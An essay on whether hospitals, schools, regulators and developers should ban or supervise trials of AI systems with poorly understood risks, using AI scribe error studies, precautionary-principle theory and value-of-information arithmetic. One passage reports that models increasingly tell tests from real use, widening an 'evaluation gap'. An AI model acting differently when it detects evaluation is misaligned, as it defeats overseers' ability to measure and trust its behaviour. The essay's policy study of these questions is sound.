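# Banning or Trialling AI Systems Whose Risks Are Poorly Understood

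## The choice an organization faces when it cannot describe a system's risks

Organizations that buy, regulate or build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often have to decide whether to allow a system before anyone can say how dangerous it is. They can forbid it until they know more, or let a limited group use it under supervision and learn from the result. Schools, hospitals and governments have tried both since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and in 2026 the companies that build the most capable models faced the same choice about their own products. The disagreement over this choice is partly about how dangerous AI is, and perhaps more about what to do before the danger is known.

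Suppose a hospital's doctors ask for an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to correct and sign. The hospital would like to know how often the drafts will be wrong about its own patients, but nobody knows.

Ontario came close to this case. Its purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, drew up a list of approved AI scribe vendors for the province's health-care providers. To check accuracy, the agency sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals review the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), found that all 20 approved vendors had submitted notes with errors. Nine systems made things up, including a statement that there were no masses when nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from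 the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 left out key details of a patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score with no minimum mark, so a vendor could score zero on it and still make the list.

Twelve in 20 is the share of products that got a drug wrong at least once in two recordings. Those figures are not error rates, so a hospital cannot use them to work out how many of its next thousand notes will name the wrong drug.

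### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921, and later writers added ignorance. Under risk, the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes and has grounds for assigning each a probability. Suppose the hospital knew that 2 notes in 100 name the wrong drug and that the signing doctor catches nine in ten of those errors. Of 10,000 notes, 20 would then enter the record with the wrong drug, and the hospital could weigh those 20 errors against the hours its doctors save. Under uncertainty, it can still list the outcomes but has no firm basis for the probabilities. It knows that a scribe can name the wrong drug, but not how often this one will. Under ignorance, its list leaves out some of the possible outcomes.

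In *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise*, the science-policy scholar Andy Stirling adds ambiguity, where there is some basis for probabilities but people have not settled what the outcomes are. Stirling objects that ordinary risk assessment multiplies outcomes by probabilities, so it cannot be done when either is missing.

Many statisticians would deny that the probabilities can ever be missing. On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses a degree of belief, so anyone can write down a prior, the probability given to a possibility before new evidence arrives. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, Stirling objects that this claim blurs the difference between cases where the numbers settle the matter and cases where they have no firm basis. The dispute matters less to the hospital than it may seem. The hospital can write down an error rate of 5%, but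 if that figure is a guess, it should change a lot after the hospital checks its first hundred notes, whereas a figure based on a million notes should hardly change. If 30 of a hundred randomly chosen notes contained an error, the true rate would probably lie between about 22% and 40%, and the guess would be worth very little. Bayesians and non-Bayesians alike can usefully call this sensitivity to new evidence "uncertainty".

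An AI scribe presents mostly uncertainty, with some ambiguity and a little ignorance. The best evidence comes from *One note in three* (2026), in which Fox, Markham and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The lead author lists a company address, though the paper evaluates none of its authors' own products. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and two further AI reviewers tried to refute each important one. At least one error survived this review in 31.3% of the notes. For three reasons, this is not the number the hospital was missing.

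One is that the rate varied with the consultations tested, from 43.4% for recorded British primary-care consultations, in which actors played the patients, to 28.3% for American outpatient encounters. A hospital's own patients may differ from both groups. For example, *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that in simulated encounters with an interpreter, two scribes carried 11 and 12 of the interpreter's 20 errors into the note. Of the 10 errors in which the interpreter had garbled the patient's own words, they carried over 8 and 10. A vendor's English-only test would therefore miss a source of error in a hospital with many interpreted consultations.

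The rate also varied with the standard for counting errors, and by much more. The reviewing model upheld 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors when told to refute them wherever that was defensible, and 79.0% of the same sample when told to be lenient. Depending on the standard, Fox and colleagues could report that anywhere from 28% to 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. This is more what Stirling calls ambiguity than uncertainty. Collecting more notes would not narrow the range, because the disagreement is over what counts as an error. A hospital has to decide that for itself before it can measure how often a system fails.

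One failure fitted no published list of scribe errors. A clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but two of the products recorded it as care the patient had received. This is a small example of ignorance, because nobody could have estimated the probability of an outcome that nobody had thought of.

Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from large amounts of data rather than following rules written by hand, so their developers cannot tell what they will do by inspecting them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, reports that, as a result, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, the systems' inner workings remain poorly understood, and test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. This last problem, which the report calls the "evaluation gap",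 has grown as models have become better at telling a test from real use. Buyers can see even less than developers. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* points out that the underlying models are proprietary and differ between products, so outsiders can check only the outputs. The products may also change without the buyer knowing. None of the three scribes gave Fox and colleagues a version number, so they could only date their results.

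More of the possible effects are unknown with a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. An organization can at least try to list the ways an AI scribe could do its one job badly, but users of a general-purpose model choose what job it does. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the ethicist van de Poel (2015) contrasts new technologies with medical treatments. Researchers starting a clinical trial usually know a treatment's possible effects, even if they are unsure of the probabilities, whereas some effects of a new technology are discovered only after its introduction. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies this argument to AI at work, because people do not always use a tool in the way its engineers expected.

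### The options between refusal and open use

A ban, at one end of the range, forbids all use of a system within the rule-maker's authority. A moratorium is a ban with a stated end or review date. The date matters because without one, nobody has to reconsider the ban. In November 2024, South Australia's health department banned its staff from using generative AI pending an evaluation of the risks, according to AusDoc's *State health department bans doctors from using generative AI such as ChatGPT*. A rule of that kind becomes a moratorium only when somebody sets a due date for the evaluation.

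Adoption with later correction is at the other end. Everyone who wants the system may use it, and the organization fixes problems as they appear. Ontario's list was close to this. Doctors received guidelines telling them to review each note by hand, but the province did not require the scribes to include a step where doctors confirmed they had done so. The technology scholar David Collingridge described the weakness of this approach as a dilemma of control. As van de Poel summarizes it, a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unclear, but may be too entrenched to change by the time they are clear. For example, a hospital that has rebuilt its appointment times around faster notes will find the scribe hard to give up.

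Between the two ends lies the supervised trial. (When a regulator or organization runs one under special rules, limiting who may use the system and for what, people call it a sandbox.) Plenty of organizations announce a "pilot" that is really the first month of adoption, so it is worth being strict about what makes a trial supervised. There are four features:

- a cap on scale, so that whatever goes wrong goes wrong for few people
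- monitoring, meaning that someone checks the outputs against what really happened
- a stopping rule, written beforehand, that names the findings that would end or expand the trial
- a way back, so that the organization can return to its earlier practice and undo what the system did

An American pilot shows a realistic scale for the cap and the monitoring. In the pilot, reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians used an AI scribe for two months in 2024. The scribe helped to write 7,545 notes. The physicians checked 356 of them, under 5%, for omissions, material that did not belong, invented content and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if uncorrected. They were checking notes from drafts they had used themselves. Even this limited monitoring is much more informative than two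 simulated recordings, because it covered real patients at the clinics using the scribe.

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* illustrates the other two features. It lets developers test certain high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. The developer must write a plan that specifies the places, people and period of the test and how it will be monitored. A national authority must approve the plan, though in most cases it counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The test may last six months, with one extension of six more. A time limit is a crude stopping rule, since it ends the trial on a set date regardless of what the trial has found. A better rule for the hospital might be to stop if any wrong drug reaches a pharmacy, or if more than a set percentage of notes fail an agreed check. Without such a rule, people who like the tool can dismiss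 a bad result as unusual.

*Article 60* is more demanding about whether a trial can be undone. Qualified people with the authority to intervene must oversee the test, and they must be able to reverse or disregard anything the system recommends. Participants may withdraw without giving a reason and ask for their data to be deleted. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* treats the ability to cancel as part of the definition of an experiment. In practice, a trial can often be only partly undone. The hospital can switch the scribe off in an afternoon, but the notes stay in the record, and other clinics may have copied and acted on them. An assessment of irreversibility, or how far a harm can be undone once someone finds it, therefore has to cover the outputs as well as the software.

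### Two errors, one of them hard to see

An organization that cannot describe an AI system's risks may ban a system that would have done no serious harm, or allow one that causes it. Governments face the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm.

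A mistaken ban is harder to detect than a mistaken trial. After a hospital bans an AI scribe, its records look the same whether the scribe was safe or dangerous. They contain notes typed by tired doctors and no incidents involving a scribe. Yet a mistaken ban still does harm. One vendor's study, which Fox and colleagues cite with due suspicion, found invented content in 31% of AI-drafted notes and in 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same encounters. Even if the true gap is wider than a vendor would like, physicians' notes also contain invented content, and a scribe might do better on some tasks. A hospital that bans scribes will never discover those cases, because no incident report will show that a scribe would have done better.

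Adopting a harmful system at least generates evidence that may expose its errors, as when a pharmacist queries a prescription or a patient reads the note and complains. But errors can also go unnoticed. A doctor skimming a scribe's fluent draft will notice a wrong drug more easily than a missing sentence about depression. Fox and colleagues also found notes of telephone consultations that recorded a physical examination. In one, the clinician had said aloud that an examination was impossible, but the note described the rash. A colleague who reads that note a year later has no reason to doubt that the examination took place.

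A mistaken ban can last for years because nothing inside the organization prompts anyone to reconsider it, while a mistaken adoption may be discovered, but only after it has hurt someone. When harms are modest and people notice them quickly, this difference is a reason to let a few people use the system. It is a much weaker reason when the harm is slow or hidden, and no reason when the first evidence would be a catastrophe.

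However, an organization can learn about a system without using it. Some evidence about a system's effects appears only when people use it (learning by use), while other evidence arrives with time or research whether or not the organization takes part (learning by waiting). A hospital that bans AI scribes this year can read next year's audits of other hospitals. How much of that evidence it can expect depends on who else is still using the system, and therefore on who imposed the ban.

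### What a ban removes, and for whom

When a user organization, such as a hospital, bans an AI system, the system remains available elsewhere. The organization loses fairly little by waiting, because it can learn from others that go on using the system. But the ban is also incomplete, because the organization has authority over its own staff and equipment and not over the system. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in 2023, but pupils could still open it at home. At an Ontario hospital in 2024, an unapproved transcription tool that a former staff member had used recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent notes to current and former staff.

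Governments can ban an AI system as employers or as regulators. When the governments of Canada and British Columbia blocked an AI website in February 2025, they acted as employers. The block covered only their own networks and devices, and the public could still use the site. A regulator's ban binds every organization in its territory, so it protects people whom no single hospital could protect, including the patients of careless hospitals. But it also prevents cautious hospitals from learning from others nearby that would have used the system. Evidence from use then has to come from abroad, from other patients under other rules. If the regulator is wrong, the mistake applies across the whole territory at once. This is one reason for a law to keep a supervised route open alongside its prohibitions, as the EU AI Act does for many high-risk systems, though not for the practices it forbids outright.

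A developer that declines to release a model keeps it from everyone outside the company. No hospital or regulator can keep a system so completely out of use. Several developers have written this option into their policies. According to Bengio and colleagues, Meta's framework calls for withholding a model if its risk is "high" and stopping development if it is "critical". But a developer that withholds a model learns about it only from its own tests and staff. The refusal also keeps such a system out of use only until a rival offers a similar one, after which it mostly affects whose model people use.

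The developer's version of a supervised trial is staged release, in which a small group receives the model first and wider groups later. A company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access can reverse the release by withdrawing that access. If it instead publishes the weights, the numbers produced by training that let anyone with suitable hardware run the model, it cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards and run the model where no one is monitoring. Adoption with later correction is therefore hardly an option for open weights, because the old model stays in circulation even if the developer publishes a better one.

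## The case for prohibiting first

The case for prohibiting first is strongest for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. The argument comes from environmental and health regulation, where asbestos is a standard example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes how people often disregarded possible harms, such as lung disease from asbestos, because nobody had proved a causal link. By the time somebody had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

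### Who has to prove what

Such cases led people to the precautionary principle, which has many versions. The standard example of a weak one is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which a United Nations conference produced in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It leaves open which measures to take and who has to prove what. A hospital that applied the same rule to AI scribes could therefore ban them, try them on one ward, or merely make doctors confirm that they had read each draft.

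The standard strong version of the precautionary principle dates from 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network convened about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. Their statement drops the Rio Declaration's requirements that the threat be serious or irreversible and that the precautions be cost-effective. It also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

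Neither text demands a ban, but an older one, the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982, comes closer. Under the charter, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), activities should not proceed when their "potential adverse effects are not fully understood". Applied literally to AI, this rule would forbid every frontier model now in use.

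The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. A product whose risks are unknown can be sold if someone must first show that it is harmful to have it banned, but not if the seller must first show that it is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the seller would have to prove safety only to an agreed threshold, not with absolute certainty. The rule also affects how much evidence there will be. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to study it, while a company whose product is presumed safe may prefer not to learn about its risks. Ontario's scribe vendors, for example, could win approval with a score of zero for accuracy, so they had little reason to check how accurate their products were.

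*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence. It argues that general intelligence may not have been good for the survival of species that have it, and concludes that developers should have to show that the risks are manageable. The paper explicitly stops short of a ban, but its requirement could work much like a ban with no end date, because developers cannot meet a standard of proof that nobody has defined. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to define acceptable risk for frontier AI and how to make deployment decisions when many impacts are hard to quantify.

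British safety regulation has a standard that might fill the gap, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses applying it to frontier models. A risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning its owner may stop reducing it once the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A developer could at least hope to meet this standard, but someone would still have to estimate the remaining risk, and nobody has such an estimate for a frontier model.

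### When the worst case should decide

In the 2006 paper *A Core Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to turn the precautionary principle into a decision rule. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes, not their probabilities.

Maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option is worth 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while the other is worth 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst case is 6 rather than 5, even though this means giving up 8 points in one scenario to gain 1 in the other. A rival rule, minimax regret, ranks options by the most they could fall short of the best available choice. It selects the second option, which could fall short by only 1, compared with 8 for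 the first. Each rule has defenders who consider it the right reading of precaution.

Gardiner's solution was to keep maximin but restrict it to cases that meet conditions adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, there are four:

- nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure
- the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
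- the other options have unacceptable possible outcomes
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic

The last condition prevents far-fetched threats from determining every decision. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, it is the one point on which all scholars of the principle seem to agree.

Gardiner (2004) argues in *Ethics and Global Climate Change* that some possible outcomes of climate change are catastrophic and that nobody knows the probability of abrupt change. A widely endorsed estimate puts the cost of stabilizing emissions at "only" 2% of world production. One might therefore say that people care little about what they would give up, compared with what they could lose.

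Suppose a school is deciding whether to ban a chatbot. The chatbot probably meets the first condition at the start, since nobody knows how often pupils will copy its answers or believe its mistakes, but the school could learn a good deal about that within a term. The second condition is doubtful, because a school that wants the chatbot presumably expects it to improve teaching, for example by giving extra help to pupils who have none at home. The third condition is mostly unmet. If a class learns less algebra because a chatbot did the homework, the loss is real, but a teacher can usually repair it.

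One exception is that a chatbot might encourage a distressed child to self-harm, which is realistic enough to consider and which no school could accept. This is a good argument against letting children confide in a chatbot unsupervised, but a much weaker one against a teacher using it on the classroom screen. Even for unsupervised use, the school's ban would not rule out the worst case, because pupils can open the same chatbot at home, as New York's schools found. If the worst case is equally possible with or without the ban, maximin gives no reason to prefer the ban.

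A frontier model fits the conditions much better. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes both the effects of such models and their likelihood as uncertain. Some of the argument for the third and fourth conditions comes from developers' own documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which defines a catastrophic outcome as having "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". The developer considers such an outcome only if someone can identify a causal pathway to it and define a threat scenario that testers can simulate. It names cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons as the most urgent areas. A company that has written this can hardly dismiss the danger as imaginary, though a pathway it lists may still be very unlikely.

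The second condition is the difficult one, because people care a great deal about what a frontier model might do for medicine or science, and the developer cares about its revenue. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. A frontier model could meet the condition on that reading, but the argument would then rest mostly on the claim that nothing could compensate for the worst case. A less demanding answer depends on how long the ban lasts. A three-month moratorium postpones the benefits by about three months, while a permanent ban gives them all up. Someone who values the benefits highly could still consider a three-month delay a small loss, so Gardiner's conditions support a moratorium on a frontier model more readily than an indefinite ban.

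They also require that the cautious option avoid the catastrophe. A developer that withholds a model cannot guarantee this if a rival will soon release a similar one, which is one reason some people want a law against superintelligent AI rather than promises from individual companies.

### Small chances of ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, by the statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues (2014), makes a different argument. It defines ruin as a loss from which a system cannot recover, as when a gambler has no money left to bet or a species dies out. A risk of ruin that looks acceptable once will look acceptable the next time too, and someone who keeps accepting it will eventually be ruined.

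If each round carries an independent probability $p$ of ruin, the chance of surviving $n$ rounds is $(1-p)^n$. With a 1% risk per round, that chance is 90% after 10 rounds, 61% after 50, 37% after 100 and below 1% after 500. With a risk of one in ten thousand, which Taleb and colleagues use as their example of a small risk, it falls to 37% after 10,000 rounds. If a "round" is the release of a new frontier model, 100 rounds could come fairly soon, because many companies release several models a year.

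The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. If developers instead learn from each release, so that a 1% risk in the first round halves in every later round, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. Whether repeated releases lead to near-certain ruin therefore depends on whether safety improves faster than the models become dangerous, which the arithmetic cannot determine. Taleb and colleagues do not consider the possibility of falling risk when they advise treating any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

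Their argument about evidence is stronger. Ruin leaves nobody able to apply the lesson, and a record of survival is weak evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that releases are harmless and that each carries a 1% risk of ruin. After 100 releases without disaster, they should still give the dangerous case a probability of about 27%. If the risk in the dangerous case is one in ten thousand per release, the probability should still be close to 50% after the same 100 releases. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn about catastrophic risks through trials. Taleb and colleagues add that in some complex systems, controlled experiments cannot reveal every systemic consequence that would occur in real conditions.

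Supporters of prohibiting first argue that doubts about forecasts of disaster do not weaken their case, because the truth could be worse than predicted as well as better, and the worse outcomes matter more where ruin is possible.

This argument applies to few decisions, because Taleb and colleagues reserve the principle for harm that can spread through a whole system and cannot be undone. They leave local harm to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They accept nuclear power in small quantities, because engineers have studied its dangers extensively and a meltdown stays fairly local. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, because the crops can crossbreed with wild plants and nobody could then separate them. Many people who accept the mathematics will doubt that these crops belong in the same category as extinction, so the classification needs as much defence as the mathematics does.

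"The Precautionary Principle" reserves prohibition for risks of widespread ruin and treats the risks of nuclear power as more limited. The risks of a school chatbot are also limited, and may be much smaller. A bad year at one school does not ruin the next school, which may even learn from it. The paper's discussion of the nineteenth-century potato famine, in which dependence on a single crop raised the risk of ruin, suggests that relying on one model could be more dangerous, because a single flaw would reach most schools at once. But schools could still correct a flaw in a homework tool.

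Whether a frontier model is more like the nuclear plant or the crops depends on how its developer releases it. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, so such a model is more like the plant, unless it has already helped someone start something that spreads by itself, such as an epidemic. Open weights are more like the crops because nobody can recall them.

The weakest step in Taleb and colleagues' argument is treating the harm of ruin as infinite, so that any probability of ruin above zero outweighs every finite benefit. A ban might also carry some tiny chance of ruin, for example if a withheld model would have helped to stop a pandemic. Both options then have infinite expected harm, and comparing them gives no reason to prefer either. Taleb and colleagues answer a related objection, that the world needs genetically modified crops to prevent famine, by comparing it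 to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They think better agricultural policy could reduce hunger without the crops. That reply works only where a safer remedy exists. The case for caution can instead rest on a very large finite loss and a risk that recurs without shrinking.

### Control while it is still easy

David Collingridge's dilemma of control, from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), gives a reason to act early even when a technology does not threaten ruin. By the time its harms are clear, people may depend on it too much to change it easily. One of Collingridge's examples is the motor car. An early British royal commission worried about cars chiefly because of the dust they raised from untarred roads, and cities grew around the car before anyone understood how it would affect them.

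A school could come to depend on a chatbot within a few years. Teachers rewrite the coursework on the assumption that pupils have one, the school cancels its older learning software, and new staff arrive who have never taught without one. Each of these steps can be reversed, but together they make a later ban expensive. Customers who build products on a frontier model will also resist its withdrawal, and their complaint will be reasonable.

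A ban keeps the system easy to control while the organization waits, but it gives up what the organization could learn only through use. Formal models of delay weigh that loss against the harm of entrenchment. Collingridge favoured choices that people could easily correct once they found a mistake, and did not recommend prohibition as the general answer. The dilemma therefore supports a ban when entrenchment is fast and research elsewhere will produce evidence anyway. When neither is true, it supports keeping use small and easy to end.

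### The risks of a ban

Sunstein denies that a ban is the safe option. The strong precautionary principle requires regulation of any activity that might cause harm, even if nobody can show that harm is likely. But regulation might cause harm too, and so might doing nothing. If the principle applies to every possible risk, it forbids the activity, the ban and everything in between, which is why Sunstein complains that it "leads in no direction at all".

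This objection is strongest when someone presents a ban as free of risk. A school that forbids chatbots may send its pupils to use them at home, where no teacher sees what they ask. A hospital that forbids AI scribes still has the errors that tired doctors make in their notes. If a developer withholds a model that could find software flaws, criminals may find them first. Under the strong principle, each of these possible harms is enough to forbid the ban.

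Sunstein also explains why the principle nevertheless seems to give advice. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they give more weight to a harm from a new system than to a benefit they never received. They also notice dangers that come easily to mind and overlook the side effects of regulation. Newspapers report a chatbot's dreadful advice to one child, but not the pupil who would have passed mathematics with its help. These tendencies could lead an organization to ban a system without comparing it with the alternative.

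Defenders reply that Sunstein has attacked a version of the principle that hardly anyone holds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall argues that the objection assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions require a severe threat, and case studies of past regulation suggest that the two risks are often far from equal. This answers the objection to the principle in general, but the objection still seems to me logically right when applied to the Wingspread wording, which sets no level of severity.

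Gardiner replies by narrowing the principle so that the conflict disappears. If maximin applies only where the other options could end in catastrophe and the cautious one could not, it cannot justify both imposing and rejecting the same ban. Gardiner adds that many critics who think they are refuting the principle are really disputing whether its conditions hold in a particular case. This is often true of arguments about AI, where one side doubts that catastrophe is realistic and the other doubts that the benefits are worth much.

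Clarke (2009), in *New technologies, common sense and the paradoxical precautionary principle*, accepts that this reply removes the paradox, but objects that the resulting rule covers far fewer cases than advocates of strong precaution want. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, suspects that the rule is also trivial. Almost any sensible rule would recommend a precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe with almost no downside, and real decisions usually involve harder trade-offs. The charge is fair if Gardiner's rule is meant as a theory of precaution, but the rule is still useful as a checklist because it shows which fact a proposed ban depends on, as it did for the school whose pupils had the chatbot at home.

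Steel's own version is meant to cover the harder cases. It begins with the weak principle, that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. Critics call this empty, since nobody demands complete certainty. Steel answers that the principle rules out any decision method that stalls when the science is uncertain. A committee would violate it by refusing to restrict a model until it has a full cost-benefit analysis, because such an analysis needs probabilities that do not exist.

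Each application of the principle then has to specify a harm, a level of evidence and a precaution. The precaution has to be consistent, meaning that the same version of the principle does not also recommend against it. It also has to be efficient, meaning that it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

Steel gives the example of a version that would ban any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. Applied to a frontier model, this version fails the consistency test, because a ban might also lead to irreversible harm, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment the model would have helped to find. A more demanding version might require a specific, scientifically plausible pathway to mass death. Releasing a model could meet that standard if testers had shown that it gives real help with a biological weapon. A three-month delay probably would not, so this version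 could consistently support the delay. An indefinite ban on all frontier models is harder to justify this way, because over decades it becomes easier to describe a disaster that the missing models would have prevented.

This is a better answer to Sunstein than Gardiner's, because it requires defenders of a ban to examine the ban's own dangers by the same standard. But it leaves a good deal to judgement. People who disagree about how much evidence a threat needs will reach different versions of the principle, and both may be consistent.

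The efficiency test also weakens the case for prohibiting first because, under Steel's principle, a less burdensome restriction is preferable to a ban if it would prevent the same harm. A hospital that lets 31 doctors use an AI scribe and checks their notes has already limited most of what could go wrong. A developer cannot limit harm this way if a single misuse by a trial participant could start an epidemic, or if someone could steal the model's weights during the trial.

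## The case for a supervised trial

The main argument for a supervised trial is that a ban produces no evidence to help the people who imposed it decide when to lift it. A review date only partly solves this problem, because if no new evidence has arrived from elsewhere by then, a hospital will presumably renew the ban.

Using an AI system produces evidence about it, including evidence nobody had thought to look for. Providence, an American system of 52 hospitals, built a private version of ChatGPT for its 120,000 staff because it did not want to ban the original and push people to use it on their own computers. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Providence created its own ChatGPT*, Providence records what staff ask and tells them so. In about six weeks, 3,400 people asked 82,000 questions. Nearly a third concerned IT and coding, and few were medical. The chief information officer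 wanted more medical questions, provided that nobody made clinical decisions from the answers, because repeated questions about a topic such as blood tests would show what to add to the medical records software. Providence opened the chatbot to every employee at once, so this was monitored adoption rather than a supervised trial, but it still produced information that a ban would not have.

### What evidence is worth

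The engineer Ronald Howard gave the standard way to value such evidence in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Howard objected that the existing mathematical theory of information dealt only with the probabilities of outcomes and ignored what they were worth. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid, and asks what it should pay a clairvoyant for this information. The answer is the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from having the evidence before making it.

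Suppose a hospital gives a probability of 0.3 to an AI tool being harmful. Adopting the tool is worth +100 if it is sound and −400 if it is harmful, in whatever units the hospital uses to compare saved hours with injured patients. A ban is worth 0. Adopting the tool with no further evidence is then worth

$$0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 400 = -50,$$

so the hospital bans it. This is a sensible decision, though it will be wrong seven times in ten.

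With perfect information, the hospital would adopt the tool if it is sound and ban it if it is harmful, for an expected value of $0.7 \times 100 = 70$. The hospital would otherwise ban the tool and get 0, so perfect information is worth 70. Health economists calculate the same quantity before they pay for research. *Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design*, a paper on planning clinical trials, uses it as a first filter, because a study can be worthwhile only if it costs less than perfect information is worth. The hospital can therefore reject any trial that costs more than 70 without working out the details.

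Real trials make mistakes. Suppose this one catches 80% of harmful tools and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. Out of 100 such tools, 70 are sound and 30 are harmful. The trial passes 63 of the sound ones and 6 of the harmful ones. If the hospital adopts whatever passes and bans the rest, it gains 6,300 from the sound tools and loses 2,400 on the harmful ones. The net gain is 3,900, so the trial is worth 39 per tool before its own costs, a little over half of what the clairvoyant could offer.

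Now suppose the trial catches only 40% of harmful tools. It still passes 63 sound ones, but it also passes 18 harmful ones. Adopting every tool that passes would gain 6,300 and lose 7,200, so the hospital should ban the tool whether it passes or fails. A pass is still evidence, since it lowers the probability of harm from 30% to 22%, but the trial is worth nothing because its result doesn't change what the hospital should do.

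Adopting a sound tool gains 100 and adopting a harmful one loses 400, so adoption makes sense only when the probability of harm is below 20%. To justify adoption, a pass in the trial must lower that probability from 30% to below 20%. With the same 10% rate of false alarms, the trial must catch more than 47.5% of harmful tools.

A trial has value only if some possible result would change the decision. A hospital that has already signed a five-year contract for an AI scribe, or a school board that has promised parents to keep chatbots out of classrooms, can learn a lot from a trial and still gain nothing, because it has already made its decision. Anyone proposing a trial should be able to name a result that would lead to adoption and one that would lead to a ban.

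The 0.3 probability of harm is only a guess, but the case for the trial doesn't depend much on it. With the 80% catch rate, the trial is worth 23 if the probability is 10%, and 22 if it is 40%. The trial has some value at any probability between about 3% and 53%. Below that range the hospital would adopt the tool even after a fail, and above it the hospital would ban the tool even after a pass. Two managers who put the probability at 10% and 40% would disagree about what to do today, but both should want the trial.

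The catch rate is harder to estimate. Few hospitals would know whether two months of checking notes would expose 80% of harmful scribes or 40%, and in this example that difference decides whether the trial is worth running. A trial is also better at catching some harms than others. Doctors who check a few hundred notes will probably notice a scribe that often names the wrong drug, but they might easily miss one that gradually makes them worse at taking a history.

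### The price of finding out

The 39 is a gross figure. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, which applies the method to a bladder test, subtracts the money a study costs and the losses from delaying the decision. A trial of an unproven system also exposes people to it, so the hospital has to subtract any harm done to them during the trial.

Suppose the hospital expects to use the tool for five years, and the trial takes six months and involves a fifth of the doctors. The decision that follows covers only the remaining nine-tenths of the period, which reduces the 39 to about 35. The trial accounts for 2% of the possible use over the five years. Since full use without evidence is worth −50, the trial's expected harm is 1, net of the good it does if the tool is sound. If staff time and checking take away another 5, the trial is still worth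 about 29.

The trial's expected harm is only 1 because harm is assumed to grow in proportion to use, which is reasonable for wrong drugs in clinical notes. If a harmful tool would instead do all 400 of its damage on first use, the trial's expected harm would be $0.3 \times 400 = 120$, more than even perfect information is worth. With the other figures unchanged, the trial stops being worthwhile once roughly a quarter of the total damage would happen during it. A scribe is unlikely to do that much of its damage during a trial, but a system that could be misused to start an epidemic could do so in a single misuse.

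Spending can also be irreversible. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's National Health Service on which technologies to use, sometimes recommends a promising technology while its makers collect more evidence. If early use involves large costs that can't be recovered, NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments* tells its committees to be more confident beforehand that the technology will offer value for money.

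NICE also tells them to consider how much of the uncertainty will be resolved by research already under way. This can be a strong reason not to run a trial. If the hospital could wait a year and get equally good evidence from other hospitals for free, it would lose one of the five years, so the 39 would shrink to about 31. That is still slightly better than the 29 from running its own trial. Waiting looks worse if the other hospitals' patients differ, because evidence about them might miss too many of the tools that would be harmful at this hospital. And if every hospital waits for the others, nobody runs the trial. One answer is for a national body to organize a trial and share the results, since the 29 includes only the evidence's value to one hospital.

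### Drug trials as the model

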